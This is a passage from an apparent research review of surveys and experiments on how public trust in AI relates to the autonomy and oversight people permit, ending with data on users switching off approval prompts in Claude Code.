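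The gap between the parties is much larger on a different question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports surveys of 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. In the second survey, 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Republicans may be reluctant to fault a government their own party leads, whatever they think of AI.

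Both Annenberg surveys asked whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on the country over ten years, but neither asked about trust. In the summer, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected a negative impact, compared with 29% of heavy users. The two groups were much closer on regulation: 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little. Similarly, Anthropic found that people who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted every institution more than the general public did, but were about as likely to favor government involvement (74% compared with 71%).

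Demand for regulation is therefore a poor measure of how much autonomy people would permit, as we would expect from Aghion and colleagues' model. Rules can also make people more comfortable with autonomy. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, but some of those people might welcome a highly autonomous system that met the standards.

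### Who should be in charge

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* in March and April 2025, using a panel run by the research organisation RAND. Respondents rated, on a ten-point scale, how important it is for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems; 48% chose ten and 78% chose six or more.

Respondents then picked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above". "None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among people who named an arrangement, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

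Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. But the list had no separate "don't know" option, so people with no opinion and people who distrust every institution listed would both choose "none of the above". Jacovi and colleagues' distinction between distrust and lack of belief matters here, because people who distrust every possible overseer may oppose any arrangement, while people with no opinion might accept one that worked.

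In a regression, each extra point a person gave to the importance of monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23% and the odds of choosing the US government by about 12%, but lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. A person who rated monitoring at ten instead of five would have about 2.8 times the odds of choosing the multinational partnership. At least some of the people who most want oversight therefore have an overseer in mind, whereas Aghion and colleagues describe people who want regulation from officials they distrust.

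However, a forced choice ranks the options without measuring how much people trust each one. In the Anthropic survey, only 20% trusted international bodies to make decisions about AI, while 43% trusted independent experts, who were not an option in the RAND survey. The high figure for experts is consistent with Knowles and Richards's proposal for auditors. The RAND question is also about operating AI, but the paper treats the answers as views on oversight. Someone might trust a private firm to run a system only because a government agency inspects it, and a single choice wouldn't show that.

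### Trust and delegation in the same people

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the models. Between April and July 2026, the researchers surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them, such as booking travel, managing subscriptions or suggesting a diagnosis from symptoms. Each person judged one randomly selected task from each of nine areas of life, which gave 2,601 judgements.

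For each task, people said how much of it they would want an AI to do if the AI could do all of it, from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4). They also rated how much they would trust an AI agent, a human worker, and a team of both with the task, from "not at all" (1) to "completely" (5). Other questions covered privacy, money, how far the AI should take the lead in a team, and whether life would become less fulfilling if AI did the task.

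People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. Trust in the AI agent averaged 3.02, below trust in a human worker (3.41) or a team (3.43). The next table shows how much more or less automation people wanted when each factor was one point higher and the others stayed the same. The regression also controlled for area of life, age, income, politics and experience with AI.

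| Factor | Change in automation wanted (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | +0.47 |
| Wanting the AI to lead | +0.20 |
| Having used AI for this task before (yes or no) | +0.16 |
| Expecting to save money | +0.07 |
| Worrying that life would be less fulfilling | −0.08 |
| Concern about privacy | No clear relationship |
| Effect of the task on one's own well-being or identity | No clear relationship |
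| Effect of the task on loved ones' well-being | No clear relationship |
| General attitude towards AI | No clear relationship |

The trust coefficient has a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.53. In a second model, which treated the answers as ordered categories, each additional point of trust multiplied the odds of wanting more automation by 3.03. People wanted AI to do "a lot" or all of the task in 41% of cases. From there, one more point of trust would raise the figure to about 68%, and one less would lower it to about 19%.

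Trust in the agent for the particular task mattered far more than a general liking for AI. This supports Jacovi and colleagues' view that trust concerns a particular commitment, and suggests that a poll about "AI" in general would predict delegation poorly.

Trust also predicted whether people would pay anything for the service, with the odds rising by a factor of about 1.5 for each point of trust. It had no clear relationship with how much they would pay. If trust affects autonomy partly through demand, it may do so more by changing the number of customers than by changing the price each will accept.

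The results for well-being fit poorly with the general claim, A ≤ g(T, S), in which permitted autonomy declines as the stakes (S) rise. With trust controlled for in the regression, people did not want less automation of tasks that mattered more to their own lives or to people they cared about. This might be because high stakes had already lowered their trust, or because the controls for area of life absorbed the effect. The survey also measured how much a task affects well-being rather than how much harm an error could do.

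Differences between areas suggest that trust isn't the only thing that affects how much automation people want. People trusted AI much less with mental health and emotional support (2.49) than with travel (3.32), and wanted much less automation (1.51 compared with 2.40). The trust coefficient accounts for only 0.39 of the 0.89-point gap in desired automation. People trusted AI with learning as much as with travel, but wanted slightly less automation of it (2.26), perhaps because an AI can't do someone's learning for them.

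### Comparing the coefficient with the equations

Trust and automation are both measured on five-step scales, so the slope is still 0.47 when each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If D, the slope in Mohsin and colleagues' formula, is set to 0.47, the formula predicts autonomy of 0.77 at this survey's average level of trust. The actual average was 0.52.

A line with the observed slope that passes through the survey's averages is

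automation wanted = 0.28 + 0.47T

At complete trust, the average line reaches only 0.75, whereas the formula gives 1 for any task. Extending an average line to its ends is risky, but the result suggests that people withhold some autonomy even from an AI they trust completely, and the formula has no term for this.

The line does not fit the proportional reading either, because it starts well above zero. Doubling trust from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the automation people want by only about 30%, from 0.40 to 0.51.

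Neither regression can distinguish an upper limit from an ordinary upward slope. If trust sets a limit, people with no trust should almost never want AI to do the entire task, while people with complete trust should give answers across the whole scale. The first model estimates an average, which hides that difference. The second could not reveal a threshold because it assumes that trust has the same effect on the odds at every step of the scale. Wheeler and colleagues could use their existing data to check whether trust sets a limit by counting how often people at each level of trust chose each amount of automation.

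### Doing the work and having the last word

The amount of a task that an AI does can differ from the autonomy it is permitted. An agent could find a flight, compare prices and fill in every form, then wait for the user to approve the purchase. A person might say the agent does "the entire amount" of the task, although it has little authority.

Wheeler and colleagues asked people who wanted any AI involvement to describe how it should work. One wanted an agent to act "autonomously" but wanted to "approve and review major changes". Another wanted the agent to coordinate an appointment but ask before confirming it. Wheeler and colleagues call this preference "bounded autonomy". Of 2,156 usable answers, 66% included a request for help or collaboration, 48% included a request for the AI to carry out the task itself, and 26% included both.

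Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve, choose or override. If bounded autonomy means keeping authority over important decisions, this is weak support for the paper's conclusion that people often favour it. The question did not ask about approval, so people who didn't mention it may have taken it for granted or been happy to do without it. One researcher did most of the coding, and people who wanted no AI involvement were not asked the question.

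Preferences varied by task. In about 77% of answers on scheduling appointments, respondents wanted the AI to do the job itself, while in 92% of those on emotional distress they wanted help or collaboration. A single autonomy score would not capture this difference in kind, as one would expect from Engin's framework, which has three separate scales.

The participants were also unrepresentative of the public. All had used AI, 62% had a positive attitude towards it, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. They judged imaginary agents that would work for them, while Rutgers survey respondents judged systems that might make decisions about them or their neighbours. That could partly explain why participants handed over the entire task in 15% of their answers, while fewer than 10% of Rutgers respondents would let AI decide alone.

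### Where developers draw the line

Software developers have much more experience with AI agents. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft and placed their preferences on a scale that separates doing the work from approving it. This scale differs from the five levels for AI agents described at the start.

| Level | What the AI does | What the developer does |
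|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and does the work |
| 2 | Makes suggestions | Decides and does the work |
| 3 | Does the work | Must approve it before it takes effect |
| 4 | Decides and does the work | Can veto it |
| 5 | Decides and does the work | Little or nothing |

Developers described where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models independently assigned a level to each of the 1,535 task descriptions under fixed rules, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Two researchers coded a sample by hand, and their results closely matched the models' results.

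The median was level 3, with 74% of responses at level 3 or below, 10% at level 4 and 16% at level 5. Oddly, more developers would give up control entirely than keep a veto. The threshold reading could explain this if people who stop requiring approval soon stop wanting a veto as well. But the developers wrote only a few lines about their hopes for AI, so some who wanted a veto may not have mentioned it.

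The type of work made a large difference. Compared with coding and other development tasks, the odds of accepting a higher level were 67% higher for testing, review and security. They were 58% lower for design and planning, and 67% lower for a group that included mentoring, learning and communication. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that developers give AI more freedom in testing because checks are already part of the process. This fits DeBardeleben's argument that limiting the damage from mistakes can make people willing to delegate.

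The next table shows how the odds changed when a developer scored one standard deviation higher on each factor. A value below 1 means less autonomy.

| Factor | Accepting a higher level overall | Letting AI do the work (level 2 to 3) | Giving up required approval (level 3 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying with the task | 0.88 | No clear relationship | 0.78 |
| Feeling accountable for it | No clear relationship | 0.82 | No clear relationship |
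| Finding it mentally demanding | No clear relationship | No clear relationship | 1.20 |
| Experience with AI | 1.30 | No clear relationship | 1.29 |
| Tolerance of risk | 1.39 | No clear relationship | 1.46 |

How much developers valued a task had no clear relationship with any of the three outcomes. Accountability mattered when they considered letting AI do a task instead of only making suggestions. One developer wrote of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Developers who identified more strongly with a task were modestly less likely to accept AI autonomy without required approval. Stronger identification would lower a 26% chance of acceptance, for example, to about 22%.

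Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that different concerns govern the two steps. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because a clear result at one step may still be statistically compatible with an unclear one at the other. For accountability, the estimates were 0.82 and 0.91, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals.

Choudhuri and colleagues did not measure trust, because they see it as a question of whether AI can do the work, and they wanted to know whether it should. But trust can also mean willingness to be vulnerable, and in that sense it is part of whether AI should do the work, since a developer who will be blamed for the AI's mistakes is vulnerable to them. The measured factors accounted for only 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Adding stable differences between individual developers raised this to 49%, and differences in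 trust could be among them.

The results therefore can't confirm or refute a link between trust and autonomy, but they identify variables that a model based only on trust would leave out. For example, a developer who enjoys writing code may refuse to delegate it to an AI she trusts completely, while an overworked colleague may delegate it despite having little trust in the AI because he has no time to write it himself.

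The sample probably leans towards people with strong views. About 15% of the 8,000 developers invited responded, and Choudhuri and colleagues then dropped 412 respondents whose comments had too little detail to classify. Microsoft also sells AI tools and encourages their use, so developers elsewhere might let AI do less.

### Does trust lead to use, or use to trust?

The models predict a positive coefficient for trust, but wanting automation could also lead people to trust AI. They may decide to hand over a tedious job and then talk themselves into trusting the AI. People who have used AI for a task may also trust it because it worked. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, previous use predicted a wish for more automation even after controlling for trust, so experience may affect that wish both through trust and separately.

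The same ambiguity affects comparisons between countries. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) compares trust in AI with the share of workers who intentionally use it. India and Nigeria rank highest on both measures, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are comparatively low. Trust might encourage use, or use might build trust, but a younger workforce or a fast-growing economy could also raise both. Even a perfect correlation between countries would not show that the individuals who trust AI are the ones who use it.

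According to Rutgers University, the share of American adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% between late 2024 and summer 2026, while confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%. Growth in this kind of trust therefore can't have caused the rise in use, and the extra use did not raise overall trust. Some people had little choice, since 31% of employed adults said their job required AI. Using AI also doesn't mean granting it autonomy, because someone can ask a chatbot questions every day without letting it act.

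### Noise and shared habits of answering

Survey answers are noisy even when people have no reason to change their minds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, four months apart. Their answers correlated at only 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 on support for data centres in their area. Some people did change their minds between the surveys, but others probably chose a slightly different point on the scale for no particular reason.

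Random noise in a measure of trust makes the relationship between trust and autonomy look weaker than it is. If the trust ratings in the 45-task survey were as noisy as the Annenberg answers on AI's impact, and trust were the only factor in the regression, the true slope would be 0.47/0.64, or about 0.74, which is much closer to a proportional relationship.

Asking both questions in one questionnaire can instead make the link between trust and desired automation look stronger than it is. Some people tend to choose high numbers, and others give higher answers throughout because they feel enthusiastic about AI that day. If these habits and moods accounted for a quarter of the variation in each answer, the two answers would correlate at 0.25 even with no other connection. If both sets of answers were equally spread, the slope would also be 0.25, more than half the slope Wheeler and colleagues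 found. They also asked the questions in the same order for every task, so people may have tried to keep later answers consistent with earlier ones.

Controlling for general attitudes towards AI removes part of this problem. Because each person judged nine tasks, Wheeler and colleagues could remove more of it by comparing each rating with that person's own average. Someone who always chooses high numbers would no longer add to the apparent link between trust and delegation, and the analysis would show whether people delegate more of the tasks for which they trust AI more than usual. It would still be uncertain whether trust leads to delegation or the reverse without randomised vignettes, in which researchers randomly vary the description of an AI system and compare people's answers.

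## Experiments that vary autonomy, oversight or trust

Experiments can help show whether trust leads people to delegate, because researchers randomly vary what participants read or use. Most of the relevant experiments vary how much an AI does alone, or what people learn about it, and then measure trust. They are therefore better at showing how autonomy affects trust than the reverse.

### The trust paradox

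Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,008 Americans for *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. They used a conjoint design, in which each person rates several imaginary products whose features vary at random. The products were AI technologies for cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance or social media moderation. The technologies varied in who controlled them (a human, a machine, or both, with a switch between them), how often they were right (85%, 90% or 99% of the time) and who regulated them (government, industry or users). People rated on five-point scales how much they supported and trusted each use of AI, which gave 5,040 pairs of ratings.

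With the scales converted to 0–1, support exceeded trust by about 0.05. The gap was largest for police surveillance (0.059) and smallest for social media moderation (0.045). Kreps and colleagues call this the "trust paradox", meaning people support or use AI they do not trust.

The next table shows how particular features changed the ratings, in points on the original scales.

| Feature | Change in support | Change in trust |
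|---|---|---|
| Machine control instead of human control | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Shared control instead of human control | No clear change | No clear change |
| 99% accuracy instead of 85% | +0.39 | +0.37 |
| Police surveillance instead of cars | +0.15 | +0.11 |

Participants in the experiment by Kreps and colleagues preferred shared control to full autonomy. Kreps and colleagues write that participants also preferred it to full human control, but the regression doesn't support this because the difference was only 0.02 points. The human-control option was also confusing, because it described a technology with no machine involvement and then asked whether people trusted AI to do the job. Accuracy mattered about three times as much as autonomy.

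Average support can exceed average trust without contradicting the claim that trust sets an upper limit on autonomy, because A ≤ g(T, S) does not require autonomy and trust to have the same numerical value. The paradox would be a problem for the claim if many people supported autonomous systems they distrusted, since low trust would then not rule out high autonomy. A gap between two averages does not show this. A gap of 0.05 would result if one person in five rated support one point higher than trust and everyone else rated the two equally. The regression implies average support of about 3.5 and average trust of about 3.3, both above the midpoint of 3, so the typical respondent slightly trusted these technologies and supported them slightly more.

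The change in the gap between support and trust as autonomy increases is more informative. A technology under human control needs little trust, so people could support it while trusting the AI very little. If trust limits support, the gap should narrow under full autonomy. It barely narrowed, from 0.052 under human control to 0.051 under shared control and 0.049 under full autonomy. This is mild evidence against trust setting an upper limit on support. A stronger test would be to count the people who distrusted a fully autonomous system but supported it anyway, which the existing ratings would allow.

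### Why people might support AI they distrust

Kreps and colleagues ran a second experiment to look for a cause. A control group read one sentence about recent advances in AI. Six other groups read about drones, driverless cars or social media moderation, with AI either helping human judgement or replacing it. Everyone rated their support, their trust and their agreement with five statements: that they would miss out if others used the technology and they did not, that its benefits outweighed its risks, that it could do a human's job efficiently, that safeguards would improve in future, and that its workings were transparent.

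The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an experiment's effect is explained by a change in a belief, to study the least popular case, AI that replaces human moderators. This case lowered support by 18.5% and trust by 18.7% compared with the control group. It also lowered agreement with the first four statements, and this partly explained the lower support. Transparency made no clear difference. Kreps and colleagues suggest that fear of missing out, expected benefits, efficiency and optimism lead people to support AI despite distrusting it.

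This explanation is plausible, but the same four beliefs accounted for the fall in trust almost equally well. A belief that raises support and trust together can't explain why one is higher than the other. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the second experiment does not study the paradox directly. They measured the beliefs instead of assigning them at random, so some people may have seen more benefits because they already supported the technology.

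### More trust in government, less sense of control

People can also gain trust and lose a sense of control at the same time. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read about tax administration, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each topic, each person read one of five versions, assigned at random. In one, human officials did the work. In another, AI handled routine tasks and brought benefits. The other three described the same benefits but added a paragraph about a risk: that the government would come to depend on AI, that people could not effectively challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

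| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of losing control (1–7) | Views on how much AI the state should use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 | 45% wanted more |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | About 4.50 | 23% wanted more |
| AI with benefits and a risk | Below 3.21 | 5.36 to 5.43 | 66% to 71% wanted less |

The rise in trust partly reflects how trust was measured. One of the two questions was whether the government could make "quick and good decisions", and these participants had just read about AI improving a government service. The feeling of losing control had no such link to the text, and it grew even though this version mentioned no risks.

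Trust rose while the share of respondents wanting more AI halved. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that the AI described to respondents had already met their demand for it. This is probably right, because the question asked whether the state should use more AI, less, or the same amount. Someone who answered "more" after reading about human officials and "just right" after reading about AI might want the same level of AI in both cases. The answers therefore measure the change people want from the situation they have in mind, and don't show how much autonomy they would permit AI to have.

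When the text mentioned a risk, trust and support for AI both fell, as they would if trust limited autonomy. But the text could also have reduced support directly. Someone who learns that they can't challenge a bail decision has a good reason to oppose AI in the courts, whatever they think of the government. Because the researchers randomised the text and not trust itself, they can't tell whether lower trust caused any of the opposition.

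The paragraph on dependence raises a possibility missing from the equations in earlier sections. A tax office that has lost the staff who used to check returns may be unable to take work back from the AI, even if the public stops trusting it. Trust could then limit autonomy when a government introduces a system but have little effect ten years later. Wuttke and colleagues describe a similar danger as "failure by success", in which early gains lead governments to rely on AI before the public notices the risks. Their experiment took a few minutes, so it shows how people react to reading about such a future, not whether it will happen.

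### Does autonomy change trust?

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 Americans on how people respond to an AI that governs itself. Participants read about an imaginary assistant called Corion, and three of the experiments randomly varied its autonomy. The autonomous version could turn itself on and decide to read about the wind instead of doing its calculations. The other version stayed off until someone turned it on.

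The table gives the effect of autonomy, in standard deviations, on agreement that AI may harm people. The figures for the last two experiments were converted from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Increase in perceived harm | Change in support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | No clear change |
| 3 | 741 | About 0.24 | No clear change |
| 4 | 1,451 | About 0.11 | No clear change |

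In the first experiment, participants rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 when the text described it as autonomous and at 12 when it did not. Yet describing Corion as autonomous made AI seem only slightly more threatening and did not make people more willing to ban advanced AI. Describing Corion as sentient, meaning able to feel, increased support for bans in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and left it unchanged in the fourth.

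The experiments do not rule out that feeling threatened affects what people would ban. In each one, people who saw more harm also supported bans more, with correlations of about 0.5. Even if perceived harm caused all of that relationship, an increase of 0.28 standard deviations in perceived harm would raise support for bans by only about 0.14. Support rose by 0.12 in the first experiment, which was too small an increase to distinguish from chance with 254 people. The expected effect in the largest experiment was only about 0.06, too small to detect reliably even with 1,451 people.

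Corion's autonomy also differs from permitted autonomy. Corion chooses its own goals, whereas a system with high permitted autonomy may do only what its owners want, but without asking them first. People might find Corion alarming but the other system merely convenient. The questions about bans covered topics such as AI-enhanced humans, not whether an assistant should need approval. The Chinese survey of "vigilant trust" found that perceived harm isn't quite the opposite of trust.

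Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025) measured trust directly in *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*. They assigned each of 988 people, chosen to represent the UK population, to read about AI in one of three roles: a tool that analyses information, a trainee that acts under human supervision, or a manager in sole control. Each person considered both air traffic control and driving, and rated the human and AI operators on ten-point scales.

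Trust in the AI was lower than trust in the human, by 2.5 points in air traffic control and 1.8 points in driving. The AI's role changed trust by about 0.3 points at most, and trust did not fall steadily as autonomy grew. It was lowest for the trainee in air traffic control and for the manager in driving. However, the estimates for role average trust in the human and the AI, so they could understate the effect on trust in the AI. If giving an AI sole control lowered trust in the AI by 0.6 points and left trust in the human unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.3.

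The participants also read about a failure that the operators then fixed. When the AI served as a tool in air traffic control, trust in the human fell from 8.8 to 7.3 and trust in the AI from 6.3 to 5.0. Trust in the human fell by more points, but trust in the AI fell by a larger percentage (21% compared with 17%). Trust in the human after the failure was still higher than trust in the AI before it.

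People blamed the human more than the AI only when the human was supervising a trainee. Human oversight may therefore reassure the public while exposing the overseer to most of the blame. A pharmacist or doctor who expects to be blamed has a reason to refuse the role or approve very little.

### Confirming, undoing and letting go

Reading about an AI is different from using one. For You and Zhou (2026), in *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, participants tried a home system that recognises medicines and records doses. They used placebos or empty containers. The system recognised medicines in the same way throughout, but its autonomy varied:

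| | Confirm first | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Recorded a dose only after the user agreed | Recorded the dose, then let the user reverse it | Recognised and recorded doses with no routine undo |
| Trust and reliance (1–5) | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Sense of autonomy and control (1–5) | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |

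The rankings come from the 32 people who tried all three versions, and the ratings from the 27 of them who answered every relevant question. Trust did not fall when the user's check moved from before the action to after it. Trust was lower for the fully automatic version, but only the difference from the undo version was statistically clear. People liked the fully automatic version least, even though they rated it the least intrusive.

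This suggests that people can accept an AI acting without approval if they can correct it afterwards, much as physicians did in the second phase of Utah's agreement with Doctronic. But a patient can't undo swallowing a wrong pill the way she can delete a mistaken record. The fully automatic version also both started the recognition itself and removed the undo button, so either change could have lowered trust.

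You and Zhou also interviewed 11 older adults, and some preferred full automation. People with poor memory, weak eyesight or shaking hands found each confirmation an extra chore. For them, a rule requiring human approval could make the system less useful and perhaps less safe.

If autonomy lowers trust, the upper limit on autonomy depends partly on autonomy itself:

A ≤ g(T(A), S)

Suppose that, at fixed stakes, people permit autonomy equal to their trust, and that trust starts at 0.8 but falls by 0.3 as autonomy (A) rises from 0 to 1. The limit is then where A = 0.8 − 0.3A, or about 0.62, well below the 0.8 predicted from trust in the system before it had any autonomy. Kreps and colleagues measured a much smaller effect, about 0.03 on the same scale, which would lower the limit only to 0.78. On present evidence, the direct effect of autonomy on trust is too weak to change the limit much,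 though none of these experiments lasted long enough to include a real scandal.

### A close look at 392 choices

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a small online study at the Polytechnic University of Milan that gives the clearest picture of how trust and delegation vary together. In the study, 56 students watched seven short videos each and answered a question about the order of events, such as what a person did after holding a blanket. They then saw what they believed was an AI's answer, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and said what they would do if they needed a summary of a similar video: reject the AI's help, use it but check the output independently, or delegate fully.

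| Trust | Reject | Use and check | Delegate fully | Share delegating fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 | 12% |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 | 42% |

Students delegated fully in 45 of the 217 trials with trust of 3 or 4, and in three of the 175 trials with lower trust. If trust and delegation were unrelated, about 21 of the 48 full delegations would have come from the lower-trust trials. Even in the high-trust trials, students chose to check the AI or reject it 79% of the time.

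This is roughly the pattern we would expect if trust set an upper limit on autonomy, because low trust almost rules out full delegation while high trust leaves several choices open. A proportional relationship fits less well, since doubling trust from 2 to 4 raised the share delegating fully from 2% to 42%, about 26-fold before rounding.

Average autonomy is close to proportional to trust. If rejection counts as 0, checking as 0.5 and full delegation as 1, the averages at trust levels 1 to 4 are 0.22, 0.28, 0.47 and 0.71. The evidence for a limit, however, is how widely choices vary around those averages. At the highest level of trust, 37 choices were to check and 27 were to delegate fully. A formula that gives one value of A for each value of T cannot reproduce that variation.

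An upper limit doesn't fully explain the table either. Under an upper limit alone, people could still reject an AI they trust, but nobody at a trust level of 4 did. Trust seems to raise the minimum autonomy people choose as well as the maximum. The three exceptions at low trust also mean that the limit isn't strict, unless those students misread the scale or clicked the wrong option.

The threshold interpretation is harder to rule out, because students with different personal thresholds, mostly near the top of the scale, would give much the same results. Five levels of trust are too few to tell whether each person's response jumps suddenly or climbs steeply.

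Chiatti and colleagues also compared each trust rating with the same student's average. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). That would raise a 10% chance to about 62%. The survey of 45 tasks did not make this comparison within each person. However, the students rated their trust and chose a policy on the same page, so some may have tried to make the two answers agree.

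### What moved delegation when trust stayed the same

The students became more willing to delegate as the session went on, even after the researchers controlled for trust. Each further video raised the odds of delegating more by 22%, so the odds were about 3.3 times as high at the seventh video as at the first. Trust showed no such trend. The students may have grown used to the AI or become tired. Chiatti and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, but if it holds up, people could gradually hand over more work without deciding that the system deserves it.

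Half of the students also saw an editable graph of the people, objects and actions in the video. These students were far more willing to delegate than others with the same level of trust, perhaps because they could inspect what the answer was based on. The estimate is very uncertain because these groups had only 28 people, and the odds could be anywhere from 21 to 313 times as high. The graph did not make students better at matching delegation to trust, so a feature meant to support oversight may have encouraged them to delegate more.

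Individual students also differed widely. The model estimated that a student one standard deviation more inclined to delegate than average had about 79 times the odds of choosing a higher level as an average student with the same trust. An equation with trust as its only personal variable therefore could not predict what each student would permit.

The table is a weak basis for generalising. The participants were unpaid volunteers, 80% of them studied computer science and engineering, and only 56 of the 101 people who completed the initial questionnaire finished. The 392 trials are not independent because each student made seven choices, so as few as seven habitual delegators could have supplied all 48 full delegations. The researchers had not calculated beforehand how many participants they needed, and the groups were small and uneven.

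The choices were also hypothetical, as students only said what they would do with a future video and their answers had no consequences. A student who says they would check an AI's summary may not do so when a deadline is close, and the option to "use with verification" covers everything from a quick glance to redoing the work. The stakes were low and never varied, so the table can't show whether the limit falls as S rises. The study also didn't randomise trust, so a good answer from the AI could have raised both a student's trust and their willingness to delegate without one causing the other.

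### Delegation for money

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) recruited 240 Americans, who could earn a performance bonus of up to £3. Each person did ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. In every trial, they either answered themselves or let a simulated AI answer, and then saw the correct solution. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

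Biswas and colleagues found that people delegated more when they thought the AI was more likely to be right. This belief predicted delegation better than people's confidence in their own answers did, whereas models based on trust minus self-confidence weight the two equally. The researchers give conflicting accounts of whether self-confidence still mattered once they held this belief constant.

As evidence came in, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. They would therefore be too slow to withdraw some permission from an AI that gets worse and to grant more to one that improves.

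Beliefs also carried over from one task to another. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three or four points higher, although skill with pictures is weak evidence of skill at grammar. This complicates the idea that trust always concerns a particular commitment. A company could earn trust for its AI on easy jobs and keep some of that trust when the AI moves to difficult ones.

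Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study could only delegate or refuse, so it does not directly test an upper limit. People who trusted the AI but wanted some control could not choose to check its work. Accuracy also varied with the task, so its effect is hard to separate from the difference between the grammar and picture tasks.

### How typical are these results?

In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, in most of which participants' choices affected real payments. The experiments repeatedly found that people want to keep control, even over a system that performs well. In one experiment, people underused agents that demonstrably outperformed them, whether the agent was an AI or a human. People may therefore withhold some autonomy from AI for reasons unrelated to AI. In another, feedback on performance led people to rely on AI more but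 rarely removed their wish for personal control. Many of the Milan students likewise trusted the AI but still wanted to check it.

Full delegation at low trust may be more common than the Milan table suggests, because people sometimes delegate for reasons other than expecting a good result. In an experiment by Hüholt and Szech, as Irlenbusch recounts, participants delegated moral choices that affected real donations to an AI more often than to another person, apparently to shift responsibility. In a separate experiment, people who had delegated a task that turned out badly were treated more leniently if a machine had failed than if a person had. Time pressure also made people more willing to rely on an algorithm, because it lowered their confidence in their own forecasts.

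The Milan students had no deadline and nobody to blame them, so they lacked two of the main reasons for handing work to a distrusted AI. A manager who expects to be blamed for a mistake has more reason to let the AI decide. The manager's own trust could then fail to limit the AI's autonomy when the stakes are high. But this depends on who gets blamed. Irlenbusch also describes experienced workers who avoided algorithmic advice because they felt accountable for the consequences of accepting it.

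Irlenbusch warns that using an AI or delegating to it does not by itself show well-founded trust. People may follow bad advice because it came from an algorithm, or override good advice to protect their own interests. Human control is also not always safer. Evaluators in Ghana who screened teachers with an AI's help ignored its recommendations, and full automation did better.

The review is selective, so it can't show what share of all experiments found each pattern. In most of the experiments, people made decisions about their own work, money or data, or on behalf of an employer, rather than as citizens deciding what a government may automate.

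## What users and governments permit in practice

The students in Milan said what they would do with a future video, and most survey respondents judged systems they had never used. Records of what people actually permit avoid this problem, but they rarely include a measure of trust, so researchers have to infer why people gave permission.

### Turning off the approval prompts

Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, writes software by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. In early 2026 its default settings required users to approve each action, but users could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The rise was gradual, which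 Anthropic takes as a sign of "a steady accumulation of trust".

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions (a turn is the work the agent does before it next stops). Someone who has turned off the approval prompts has to watch and step in, while someone who approves every action can object at the prompt instead. Like the second phase of Doctronic's agreement, this pattern does not fit Mohsin and colleagues' equation H = 1 − A.

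Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than distrust. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users had enough help to continue alone. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

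### Why approvals could fall without more trust

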